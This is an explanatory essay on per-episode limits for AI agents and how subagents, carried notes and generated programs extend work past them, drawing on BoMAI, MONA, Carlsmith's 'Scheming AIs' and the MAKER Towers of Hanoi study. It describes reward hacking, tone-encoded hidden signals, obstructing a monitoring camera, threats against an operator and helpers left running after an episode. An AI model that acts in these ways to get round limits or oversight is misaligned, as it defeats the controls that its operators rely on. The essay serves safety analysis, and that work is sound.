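# Per-episode limits on AI agents, and how task decomposition, subagents and generated programs get round them

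## What a per-episode limit counts

An AI agent is a language model connected to ordinary software that lets it take actions, such as running a command, editing a file or searching the web, and choose its next action based on the result. A per-episode limit caps one run of an agent. It may cap the number of steps, the amount of text the model processes, the running time or how far ahead the agent plans. Engineers set these limits to control cost and to stop agents that have got stuck. Some researchers also see them as a safety measure, reasoning that an agent that must stop after a short run cannot carry out a long scheme.

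That reasoning has a gap, because a cap on one run limits only that run. Long work can still pass from one run to the next, be split among several agents, or continue inside a program that an agent wrote. Researchers disagree about how much the gap matters, and part of the disagreement comes from what the limit counts.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and returns text. The surrounding software, called a scaffold or harness, does everything else. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, lists the scaffold's parts, including the control loop, the sandbox where commands run, the code that stores and retrieves notes, and the logic for recovering from failures. A tool is any operation that the scaffold will carry out when the model outputs a call to it.

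*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model and receives a response, and this exchange is one call. If the response asks for a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. Otherwise, the response is the answer to the user, and the loop stops. A step is one pass through this loop, made up of a call and the tool use it leads to.

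Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example from the company's kit for building agents. A user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, then reads two files, then edits one of them and reruns the tests, and all three pass. A last call to the model returns a sentence of text saying that the tests pass. A cap of two tool-using steps would have stopped the agent before the edit. There is no cap by default, so the loop runs until the model stops calling tools unless the user sets one.

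The context window limits the size of each call to a model, but not the length of the run. It is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can handle in one call, input and output together. Because the prompt grows with every step, a long run will eventually fill the window. Scaffolds handle this by replacing the older part of the history with a summary and continuing the run, which is called compaction. Anthropic warns that compaction may lose specific instructions from early in the conversation.

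According to Bolin, the Codex scaffold resends the whole history with each call instead of relying on the server to remember it. Continuity between steps therefore comes from text that the scaffold supplies, and the same text, or a summary of it, can equally well be used to start a new run the next day.

An episode is one bounded run, from the starting input until the agent stops, after which its working memory is lost except for anything that was saved. Chen and colleagues instead define an episode as one complete attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or a time-out, which may stretch over several sittings. The meaning of "turn" varies even more. Anthropic uses it for one pass through the agent's loop, while Bolin uses it for everything between a user's message and the final answer, which could include hundreds of tool calls. A limit of fifty turns is therefore fairly tight in Anthropic's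 sense but hardly restricts the agent in Bolin's.

### Four limits under one name

Suppose a small firm asks an agent to keep its website working for a year and allows it 50 steps per run. The scaffold starts a run each morning. The task's own horizon, which Chen and colleagues define as the number of decisions or actions needed to reach completion, probably runs into the thousands. Limiting the agent's horizon could mean any of four things, and the firm could impose all four limits without stopping the year's work.

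Lookahead is the number of future steps an agent considers when it chooses an action. Some language-model agents write a whole plan before acting, some plan one step at a time, and some search among several possible continuations. An agent that never plans past its next action can still keep the site up, because most faults, such as an expired certificate, a full disk or a payment form broken by an update, arrive one by one and don't require a plan made months earlier. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison, on tasks that use tools to process data, in which agents that planned one step at a time were as accurate as agents that planned the whole job at the start and replanned on demand, but used two to three times as many tokens. The step-by-step agents could reason afresh at every action, so the comparison doesn't test a strict cap on lookahead, but it suggests that well-defined work can run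 to many steps without a long plan.

Most engineers would understand a limit as a cap on steps or tokens. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, has separate settings for messages, model calls, tokens and money. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* recommends using some combination of them, because a model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of finishing. One model call often adds several messages to a conversation, so a run reaches a cap of 50 messages sooner than a cap of 50 calls. When any of these settings is applied to a single run, it counts only what happens in that run. Suppose the website agent renews a certificate in 12 steps on Monday and clears a full disk in 30 on Tuesday. With one run a day and a cap of 50 steps per run, it could take 18,250 steps in a year without ever exceeding the cap. When a run does hit its cap, Anthropic's kit returns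 an identifier that lets the user resume the session with its history intact.

Limits on elapsed time don't depend on how a step is defined, but they do depend on when the clock starts and stops. Inspect has a clock for real time and a working clock that leaves out waiting, such as for a busy model or a person's approval. UK AISI cautions that the working clock can undercount, because background processes may continue during a wait, and advises users to set a real-time limit as well. For the website, a real-time limit of 15 minutes per run would change little, because the agent works only ten minutes each morning, which adds up to about 61 hours over the year.

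The span over which training gives credit is a different sort of limit, because it applies before anyone deploys the agent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure assigns rewards, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Self-Credit* (2026), an agent takes a series of actions and gives a final answer, and the whole sequence earns a single reward of 0 or 1. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the credit more finely, by combining a score for the whole sequence with comparisons of single steps, but the credit still falls within the sequence. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the term "incentivized episode" for the span over which training presses a model to optimize, and leaves open whether the model ends up caring about consequences beyond that span. Even if the website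 agent's model earned every one of its rewards on tasks of 50 steps, the scaffold will still start it again tomorrow. The main argument for short episodes depends on a separate question, which is whether such training would leave the model indifferent to what happens tomorrow.

The "time horizon" in reports on AI progress measures an agent's capability, not a limit placed on it. It is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes at a fixed success rate, such as 50%.

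### How the work continues

The simplest way for work to outlast an episode is for someone to split it across runs. Carried state connects the runs. It is anything that one episode leaves behind and the next one reads, such as a notes file or a task list. The website agent might end each run by recording what it repaired and which certificate expires in March. The website itself also carries state. Code that the agent repaired on Monday is still in place on Tuesday, so an agent can build on it even with no record of Monday. Chen and colleagues find research on accumulation across separate attempts in nearly every branch of their survey, though it makes up a minority of the research in most branches.

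An agent can also start other agents. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes a subagent as a separate agent that normally begins with a fresh conversation, works from an instruction its parent wrote, and returns only its final message. A subagent can have its own cap on steps. If the website agent uses ten of its 50 steps to start ten subagents with 50 steps each, that morning's run gains 500 steps of work while the parent's count rises by ten. Anthropic's cap on spending, by contrast, includes what subagents spend. The first agent and all the agents it starts, directly or through others, form a spawn tree. Some products have default limits on how deep the tree may grow and how many agents may run at once.

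Once an agent has written a program, the program can run without further calls to a model. The website agent could use six steps to write a script that requests the home page every five minutes and restarts the server if it gets no reply. The script would make about 105,000 checks in a year. A limit on model calls or tokens would count none of them, because the agent would already have stopped. A program may also look further ahead than the agent that wrote it, for example by comparing many sequences of actions before recommending one.

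Most such use is ordinary, and the people who run the agents want it. Any competent administrator would write the monitoring script. Anthropic recommends subagents for keeping bulky side-work out of the main conversation, for running independent jobs at the same time, and for limiting what an agent can do. For example, a subagent that reviews documents can have tools for reading but none for writing. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives the example of six agents reviewing a proposed code change in parallel, one looking for security problems, one for bugs and so on. Subagents can be less useful than they sound. *Building an internal agent* is an engineer's account of adding them to a company system, partly because the problem seemed interesting. The engineer found that they mattered little to the existing workflows and got real use from them only later, when ordinary code needed to hand a single decision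 to a model.

There are still reasons to want the limit to hold. People who set a budget expect it to limit their bill. A more serious reason is safety. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, a position paper from IBM Research, Osogami (2025) argues that designers can exclude actions that are dangerous on their own, and that a combination of a few actions differs little from single ones, but that nobody can be certain a sequence of thousands or millions of optimized actions will stay safe. Osogami therefore proposes capping the number of consecutive actions an agent may take before a human steps in. In its simplest form, the rule permits sequences of length T once there is enough evidence that all sequences of length T − 1 carry very low risk. Osogami concedes that length does not directly measure danger, but argues that the space of dangerous sequences grows with length.

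Such a rule depends on counting the right thing. Osogami's test checks whether a sequence of actions is acceptable from any starting state that would normally arise without the agent. The website agent's November run starts from a site that some 300 earlier runs have altered, so evidence that 50 steps are safe on an untouched site may not apply. Osogami recognises part of this difficulty, noting that stored results make it unclear where one run of inference ends, and that when several agents share a job, the measurement has to cover a tree or graph of all their actions. The paper has no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance.

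Five views bear on whether a per-episode limit bounds what an agent pursues overall:

- Short episodes keep aims short, because a model that has only ever earned credit within brief runs has little reason to care what happens after they end.
- Bounded calls add up, so that runs which are each short and harmless can together make a long pursuit.
- A satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected value reaches a set threshold, has reason to build a maximizer, which always takes the option with the highest expected value.
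- The people who write scaffolds and operate agents lengthen the horizon, far more than the agents do.
- A single budget from which every agent and process in the spawn tree must draw would restore the limit.

They disagree about whether a long-term goal persists when someone splits it into short tasks, whether agents extend what they can do without being asked, and whether anyone can count all the work, including work done by programs that run after the agent has stopped.

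## The case that short episodes keep aims short

An agent that works in short runs could still pursue a long-term goal, but the argument is that it would have no motive to. If every reward in training depended only on events within a run, no adjustment to the model reflected what happened afterwards. Training should therefore have weakened any tendency to give up reward in the current run for the sake of later results, because a model with that tendency would have received less reward than one that ignored them.

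Suppose training gave the website agent credit for each fault it repaired. If training counted credit across days, the agent could gain by leaving a weakness in the site on Monday and repairing the damage on Tuesday. If it counted only credit from the same day's run, the sabotage would use up some of Monday's steps and earn nothing. Over a year of such runs, the agent would provide a service made up of separate repairs. It would not be what *Scheming AIs* calls a schemer, a model that seeks high reward in training as a way of gaining power later.

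### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) applied similar reasoning to AI as a whole. The report treats advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translation or engineering design, that people develop for particular tasks and combine. A summary quoted by Sotala (2020) describes a service as a system that does a limited job with limited resources and time, and counts episodic reinforcement learning agents as services.

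Drexler argues that stronger optimization for a bounded objective should remove a system's capacity to plan beyond those bounds, much as refining a race car makes it useless as a bus. Suppose developers score a system only on its effects within a certain place, period and subject, and penalize it for the computing it uses and for side effects that matter to people. Distant and long-term effects then add nothing to the score, while the capacity to plan for them lowers it by using computing. Drexler also separates learning from acting. A training algorithm adjusts a model but performs no tasks, and engineers can keep the performance of each task apart from any learning that accumulates over many tasks.

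The argument that cost would keep out unneeded abilities is now out of date, because agents run on general-purpose language models. The model that renews the website's certificate can also translate a contract or plan a journey. The point about objectives still holds, because a broadly capable system could have aims that end with the day's work. Drexler warned, however, that following the services model would not ensure good behaviour.

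### An agent in a sealed room

There is a proof for one idealized agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). "Myopic" means that it chooses actions only to maximize reward in the current episode. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn zero reward.

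Nothing BoMAI does can affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode's rewards are final. Gaining power outside would therefore bring it no reward, even if it knew how. BoMAI learns from its entire history, including earlier episodes, and uses what it has learned to plan the current one. Memory of earlier episodes therefore does not by itself give an agent aims that run across episodes.

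BoMAI starts with a large set of possible models of the world, updates their probabilities as it gathers experience, and plans with the most probable one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and this happens more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from watching. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's involvement falls towards zero and that, in the limit, BoMAI earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

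The safety proof also has to address a subtler problem, which is that BoMAI might come to believe its reward is the number stored in the computer rather than the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that would later alter the computer's memory. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit the evidence equally well. Cohen and colleagues respond by penalizing models that need a lot of memory to simulate events during an episode. A model that may use ℓ memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. Tracking the outside world takes extra cells, so a small β heavily penalizes models in which outside events affect the current reward. As β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on models without that feature approaches one.

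This result rests on strong assumptions:

- The true world must be among the models BoMAI considers, which makes the set so large that no real computer could run the algorithm.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that routes reward through the outside world must need more memory during an episode than a true model does. The evidence offered is that, among the better agents on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment.
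- Nobody may tamper with the computer, and no information may leave the room during an episode.

Ordinary agents routinely break the last assumption. Each command from the website agent changes a live site that customers and other programs can reach during the run, so the agent's effects on the outside world can change its reward before the run ends. Limiting credit to one run removes the motive to influence what happens afterwards, but the agent still has a motive to influence people while the run is going. *Scheming AIs* makes the related point that a model with no goals beyond the episode may still fake good behaviour to gain power within it, especially if the episode is long.

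Indifference to the outside world can also be a problem. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in the conference version of the paper, consider whether BoMAI might threaten the operator with damage outside the room to get a high reward. It would have no incentive to call off the threat, because it doesn't care what happens outside. Their main answer is that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That defence isn't available against an agent connected to the internet. Such an agent might also leave a helper running after its own episode because stopping it would bring no reward.

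The proof covers only the long run. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should learn that an open door ends its reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A later paper on the same agent, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), also makes only informal claims about this period.

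### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method that can be used with real language models. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that maximize the expected value of

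r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An early step can therefore earn credit for making a later reward easier to get, whether or not anyone understands how it did so.

MONA sets γ to zero, which leaves only r₁. An agent trained on r₁ alone might never learn to prepare for anything, so MONA adds a second term, a₁, which is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. Training then maximizes r₁ + a₁. The overseer must judge the action without seeing what it leads to. Suppose the website agent makes a backup before changing a database. The backup fixes nothing, but an overseer can see why it is sensible and approve it. If the agent makes an odd change to a settings file that would help ten steps later, for reasons the overseer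 can't follow, the overseer doesn't approve it and the agent gets no credit when it helps later.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this objective, an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same feedback. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests and then poor code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward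 but wrote better code. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave it room to improve, and they believe this affected the training in subtle ways.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the finances favourably for a Welsh applicant who earned \$61,468 and spent \$61,113, but warned that an otherwise identical English applicant had very little income to spare. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's did not.

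A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but in one experiment the researchers reversed the penalty by mistake, rewarding the ordinary model for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden code. This suggests that the model did not learn to hide the information in order to evade the monitor. The researchers think it already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

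The third environment was a grid in which an agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode once it detected a block going in. Agents that optimized over enough future steps learned to obstruct the camera with one block so they could score with both, while agents that optimized one step at a time did not. Optimizing over more steps also tended to improve performance, particularly when the researchers added noise to the overseer's guidance.

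These results are good evidence that the length of training credit can change what a model learns. They are weaker evidence about long tasks, because both language-model environments had only two steps and the longer environment was a toy. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The overseer has to be able to judge each step, which is hard when a step launches a program meant to run for a year. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the method may reduce performance, since a model can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize, and they do not recommend it for current systems.

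### Credit, run length and the real episode

The span of training credit can be much shorter or much longer than a run. A model trained with MONA could work for ten thousand steps even though no step in training earned credit for later rewards. Developers could also train a model on month-long projects with one reward at the end, and an operator could then cap it at 50 steps per run. The cap would limit what the model could do in each run, but it would not change what training had taught it to pursue. The argument from motive therefore supports limits on training credit, but not the step and token caps that operators put on finished agents.

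Developers may call something an episode without checking how training treats it, so even the period over which training credits an action for its results is hard to establish. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith calls this period the "incentivized episode" and distinguishes it from the "intuitive episode", a natural-seeming unit such as a game of chess or a conversation. The two can differ. For example, a language model learns by predicting the next token, so one might call each token an episode. But training also rewards the model for computations at one token that help it predict later ones, so the incentivized episode is longer than one token.

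Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already shown this in small experiments. They built a test in which an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Its reward in each round depends on what it does now and what it did in the round before:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
| --- | --- | --- |
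| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating takes away half a point now and adds a full point to the next round. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so a truly short-sighted learner would always defect.

Basic learning algorithms almost always defected. When the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, large populations often ended up cooperating. Learners that had cooperated earlier were in a better position when they were compared, so selection favoured them even though each learner's own updates did not factor in future rewards. Another algorithm, Q-learning, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three out of five runs without any such selection. It estimates the average reward of each action, and because it tended to repeat its previous action, its estimate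 for cooperation came mostly from rounds that followed cooperation. That could make cooperating look about as good as defecting.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, designing the simulation so that the recommender's choices changed what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training made users' interests shift faster and further. As a remedy, they moved learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited another learner. This nearly eliminated the problem in most versions of the simple tests but did not work well for the recommender.

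In the population experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a single number determined how likely each learner was to defect. The learners had no plans and no idea of a future, yet selection led them to give up present reward in a way that improved later rounds. The same kind of selection could happen without anyone designing it. If a firm tried several versions of the website agent for a year and kept the one with the best record, it would be selecting for year-long results, even if the training episodes had been short. Carlsmith notes that this sort of selection may be much weaker than the pressure from training itself.

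### Goals that training leaves alone

Even if developers knew the exact span of training credit, a model could still end up with beyond-episode goals, meaning that it cares about consequences after that span. *Scheming AIs*, by Carlsmith, gives the example of a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within ten minutes, or to want as many coins as possible over all time. Both goals can produce the same behaviour in training and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either one. If the unlimited goal is simpler for the model to represent, training might produce that one. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has never selected for effects a trillion years away but has produced some people who care about them.

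Training might even reinforce a long-term goal, because the goal could lead to high reward. A model that understands its situation could seek high reward to keep training from changing its goal.

Farquhar and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that pursuing a hidden long-term strategy probably takes effort and earns no extra approval, so a model has no reason to learn one. How far this helps depends on how strictly training penalises small losses of reward, and on whether pursuing the long-term goal reduces reward, which it need not do in the coin example. They also acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee behaviour, since a model could pick up a tendency towards reward hacking from another part of its training. Training with short-term credit should therefore make long-term aims less likely, but it can't establish that a particular model has none.

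### Long aims that come from people

Defenders of the view also have to concede that rewards within short episodes can teach a model long-term aims if the person giving the rewards has such aims. Carlsmith imagines a company that immediately rewards a model for actions that look likely to increase long-term profit. The model might learn only to impress its supervisors. But if the supervisors are good enough at spotting this, the model may earn the most reward by actually pursuing long-term profit.

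MONA relies on the same possibility, since it uses approval to teach useful long-term behaviour. It protects by restricting the model to plans that the overseer finds sensible, and that protection weakens when approval depends on actual results. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment by having a fixed copy of a model finish each task and using the quality of its decision as the approval for the rewritten application. The model in training again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the fixed copy responded to that signal. Getting approval from better forecasters might not solve this. If the overseer used a prediction market, for example, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward without reporting the problem.

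The people who assign the tasks can also supply long-term aims. The website agent might have no aims beyond each morning's run, while the firm that schedules the runs wants the site to stay up all year. That aim is harmless, but an owner could use the same arrangement to pursue a harmful one. Drexler gives the example of bad actors who use strongly optimized AI to exploit internet access for open-ended gains in wealth.

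## The case that bounded calls add up to a long pursuit

An agent can contribute to a long pursuit even if training has left its model with no goals beyond the current run. Each run only has to do its own small part and leave the rest to the next run.

If a cap allows each call c steps, then n calls can take n × c steps. Capping c sets no limit on the total while n is free to grow. For a series of capped calls to become one long piece of work, three conditions have to hold:

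- **Carried state.** Each call can read something that earlier calls left behind.
- **A trigger.** Something starts the next call. It could be a schedule, a loop in the scaffold, a person or another agent.
- **Uncharged resources.** The next call can use steps, tokens or time that the cap on earlier calls did not count. Usually this just means that every call gets a fresh allowance.

A cap on each call limits the whole chain only if at least one of these is missing, and what the cap limits depends on which one is missing.

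### Removing one condition

Suppose the firm restored its website from the same backup every night and deleted the agent's notes, so that the agent started from the same site every morning. It could still do anything that fits into 50 steps, but it would never finish a repair that takes 60. Its total number of steps would keep growing, but its results would no longer accumulate. Some long pursuits would still be possible because they consist of repetition. For example, an agent can restart a server whenever it finds it down, and do so for years, with no record of earlier restarts. Outside a test environment, a firm can rarely wipe the state, because the work is meant to make lasting changes.

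Carrying state between steps in external notes can expand the range of computations a limited agent can perform. In *Computability of Agentic Systems*, Viriyasuthee (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context, whose input fully determines its output, is equivalent to a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of possible states. Viriyasuthee then gives an equally limited agent an external graph of notes. At each step the agent reads one note and a few of its neighbours, then adds a note or updates the current one and moves on. It keeps nothing in its own memory between steps. With an unlimited supply of notes, this agent can carry out any computation possible on a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a general-purpose computer. The proof lays the notes out in a line, like the machine's tape, and stores the machine's current state in them.

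*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) uses a similar design, with the language model as the processor and an external dictionary as the memory. The code that passes text between them can do only simple pattern matching, so it cannot do the hard part of the computation.

These results assume unlimited storage and a suitable rule at each step, which a real model might not follow reliably. They do show that a computation can be large even when the context window is small. When Viriyasuthee's agent can split each task into only a limited number of subtasks and cannot rewrite earlier notes, it has only the power of a pushdown automaton, a weaker machine whose memory is a stack that it can reach only from the top. This type of storage restricts which problems the agent can solve, but the agent can still run for a very long time.

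Removing the trigger limits the number of calls, because a person then has to start every run and the chain ends when they stop. Osogami's proposal for a human to step in after a set number of actions limits the chain in the same way. This safeguard is only as good as the person's judgment about whether the next run should go ahead, and it fails if the agent can schedule a run for itself. The firm also loses much of what it wanted, which was a website that somebody else looks after.

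Counting every resource against a fixed budget limits the total directly. If the website agent had 5,000 steps for the whole year, it could make 100 full runs of 50 steps and, at one run a day, would run out by about 10 April. But the budget limits only the resources it counts. If it counts tokens, a program that does the looping can run without using any of it.

### Short lookahead with a long aim

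A cap on planning depth has a similar weakness. It seems natural that an agent which looks only one step ahead can have only short aims, but reinforcement learning theory has a simple counterexample. Suppose an agent has a value function V, which gives for each situation the total discounted reward the agent would receive from then on if it always acted in the best way. In situation s, the agent considers each possible action a and picks the one with the highest value of

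r(s,a) + γV(s′)

where r(s,a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows and γ is the discount on later rewards. The agent examines one step, but V already counts everything after it. If V is exact, the choice is the best one over the whole future. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) gives the general result, which is that a policy is optimal exactly when it makes these one-step choices using the optimal value function.

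For example, suppose the website develops a fault. A quick patch earns 5 points today and 1 point a day after that. A full repair earns nothing today but 2 points a day after that. With γ = 0.9, a steady 1 point a day is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points, and 2 points a day are worth 20.

| Action | Reward today | Value of tomorrow's site | r + γV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick patch | 5 | 10 | 14 |
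| Full repair | 0 | 20 | 18 |

An agent that counted only today's reward would choose the patch. The agent with the value function gives up 5 points today for a gain that takes eight days to make up for them, and it doesn't plan any of those days. Its aim is long-term because of the content of V and the size of γ, and a cap on lookahead changes neither. MONA shortens the aim by setting γ to zero, but the overseer's approval then plays much the same role as V, so the long-term view comes from the overseer.

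No real agent has an exact value function for a sizeable task. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) restates a result that if the estimate is wrong by at most ε in every situation, one-step choices lose at most 2γε/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy. With γ = 0.9 the bound is 18ε. It is much larger than ε because the agent can make a new mistake at every later step. In the website example, an agent that valued the repaired site at 17 and the patched one at 13 would be off by 3 on each and would wrongly choose the patch. It would lose 4 points, far less than the bound of 54.

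*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through an engine-replacement example, using the value of acting at random as a crude estimate of V. One-step choices based on this estimate lost at most 2.31 points against the best policy, about 3% of what the bound allows. The loss was still large because the best policy was worth 4.31 in the same situation. Repeated rounds of estimating and choosing reached the best policy.

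Looking further ahead makes an agent depend less on V. If it plans H steps with an accurate model of the world and applies V only at the end, the worst-case loss becomes 2γ^H ε/(1 − γ^H). At γ = 0.9, ten steps of lookahead cut the bound from 18ε to about 1.1ε. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) also argues that planning several steps is more robust to certain errors in V than planning one. A cap on lookahead leaves an agent's goal just as distant, but it can therefore make the agent worse at reaching that goal, especially if the agent is bad at judging which situations are promising.

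This makes planning only a short way ahead poor evidence of short-term aims, but it doesn't show whether a particular model has long-term aims, because language models don't normally calculate V. A written procedure can also stand in for V, because it stores the result of planning somebody has already done.

### A million moves, one per agent

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested how far a chain of very small calls could go when the agents had such a procedure. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to produce the whole solution usually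 succeeded with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate fell to zero.

In the new system, MAKER, each agent made a single move. Its prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position of every disk and a procedure with two cases. If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, the agent should move it one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. The agent returned its move and the resulting position, which ordinary code copied into the next agent's prompt.

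All three conditions for a chain were present. The carried state was tiny, since 20 disks on three pegs have about 3.5 billion legal arrangements, and 32 bits are enough to record the current one. Apart from that, an agent needed only the previous move. A loop in the code triggered each call, and each had a fresh allowance of 750 output tokens. No agent had to plan past its own move or have the puzzle's completion as a goal.

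Long solutions were hard to complete reliably. If each move is right with probability p and a single error ruins the solution, the chance of s correct moves in a row is p^s. With p = 0.99, this is 37% after 100 moves and practically zero after a million.

MAKER therefore asked for several independent answers at every step and accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other. With k = 3, three matching answers settle the step. If one of the first three disagrees, the winner needs at least four votes. To estimate how well this works, Meyerson and colleagues assume that the correct answer competes with a single wrong one. The vote is then equivalent to an old gambling problem in which two players bet until one is k ahead, and the correct answer wins with probability

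p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With one step per agent, the chance of getting all s steps right is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

For the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that one answer is right (p) | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | practically 0 | 34% | 98.9% |
| 0.999 | 35% | 99.9% | above 99.99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead, k, divides the error rate of a step by about p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that a single vote is correct. At p = 0.99, raising k by one therefore allows about 99 times as many steps with the same chance of success. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the expected cost of the whole task grows in proportion to s ln s.

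In this design, very short calls made the long task affordable, because giving each agent more moves at once would cost much more. Votes count only if they match exactly, and two long sequences rarely do. By the paper's formula, with p = 0.99, an agent that made 100 moves at a time would need about 2.7 times as many tokens per move to produce a usable vote as an agent that made one. An agent that made 1,000 moves at a time would need about 23,000 times as many.

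MAKER also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format and asked again, because both faults tended to mean that the model had become confused. About one in a thousand of the shorter answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten of those above roughly 700 tokens. A tight cap on each call thus helped the chain run longer, which is the opposite of what someone using the cap as a safety measure would want.

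The researchers chose their model by estimating each candidate's error rate on a sample of steps and projecting the cost of the full run. They picked GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and set k = 3 to give at least a 95% chance of success. The open model gpt-oss-20B had a lower projected cost, but its hosting service was less reliable. GPT-4.1 mini was thousands of dollars cheaper than the other proprietary models they considered. At three answers per step, the run still took more than 3.1 million calls.

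The system solved the puzzle without an error. Most steps needed only the first three votes, but step 10,241 needed 18. In the wrong answers Meyerson and colleagues print for that step, the model misread which end of a list was the top of a stack, so it tried to move disk 13 onto disk 14, which was at the bottom of its peg. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) fairly describes the result as "zero observed errors", since voting makes errors unlikely but doesn't prove any move correct, and there was only one full run.

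### What the agents did not have to do

The agents were given a strategy for solving the puzzle and only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, meaning ideas and plans, from execution, and they deliberately tested only execution. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an announcement from the company whose laboratory led the work, likewise calls it "flawless execution of a known plan". The models often suggest the same procedure when they are given no strategy, but most year-long projects don't have a famous short solution like this puzzle's.

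Every step also used the same two-case procedure, and the error rate hardly changed as the researchers added disks, so they could estimate the odds for a million steps from a small sample. A website agent, by contrast, has to renew certificates, read error logs and answer a supplier, and there is no reason to expect p to be the same for each task.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, so a model that gets a step wrong once will probably get it right the next time. This was roughly true for the Towers of Hanoi. In two trials on the same 10,000 steps, the chosen model never got the same step wrong twice. In the full run, though, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than expected from independent errors, particularly when the analysis included the long and badly formatted answers. Discarding suspect answers reduced these shared errors, and Meyerson and colleagues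 think this may be essential on other tasks.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a case where the assumption fails. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of n checkers by sliding and jumping them past each other. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so n = 12 needs only 168. They again supplied the strategy and gave each call one move, sampling answers until one led by three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs at n = 11 but only 16% at n = 12.

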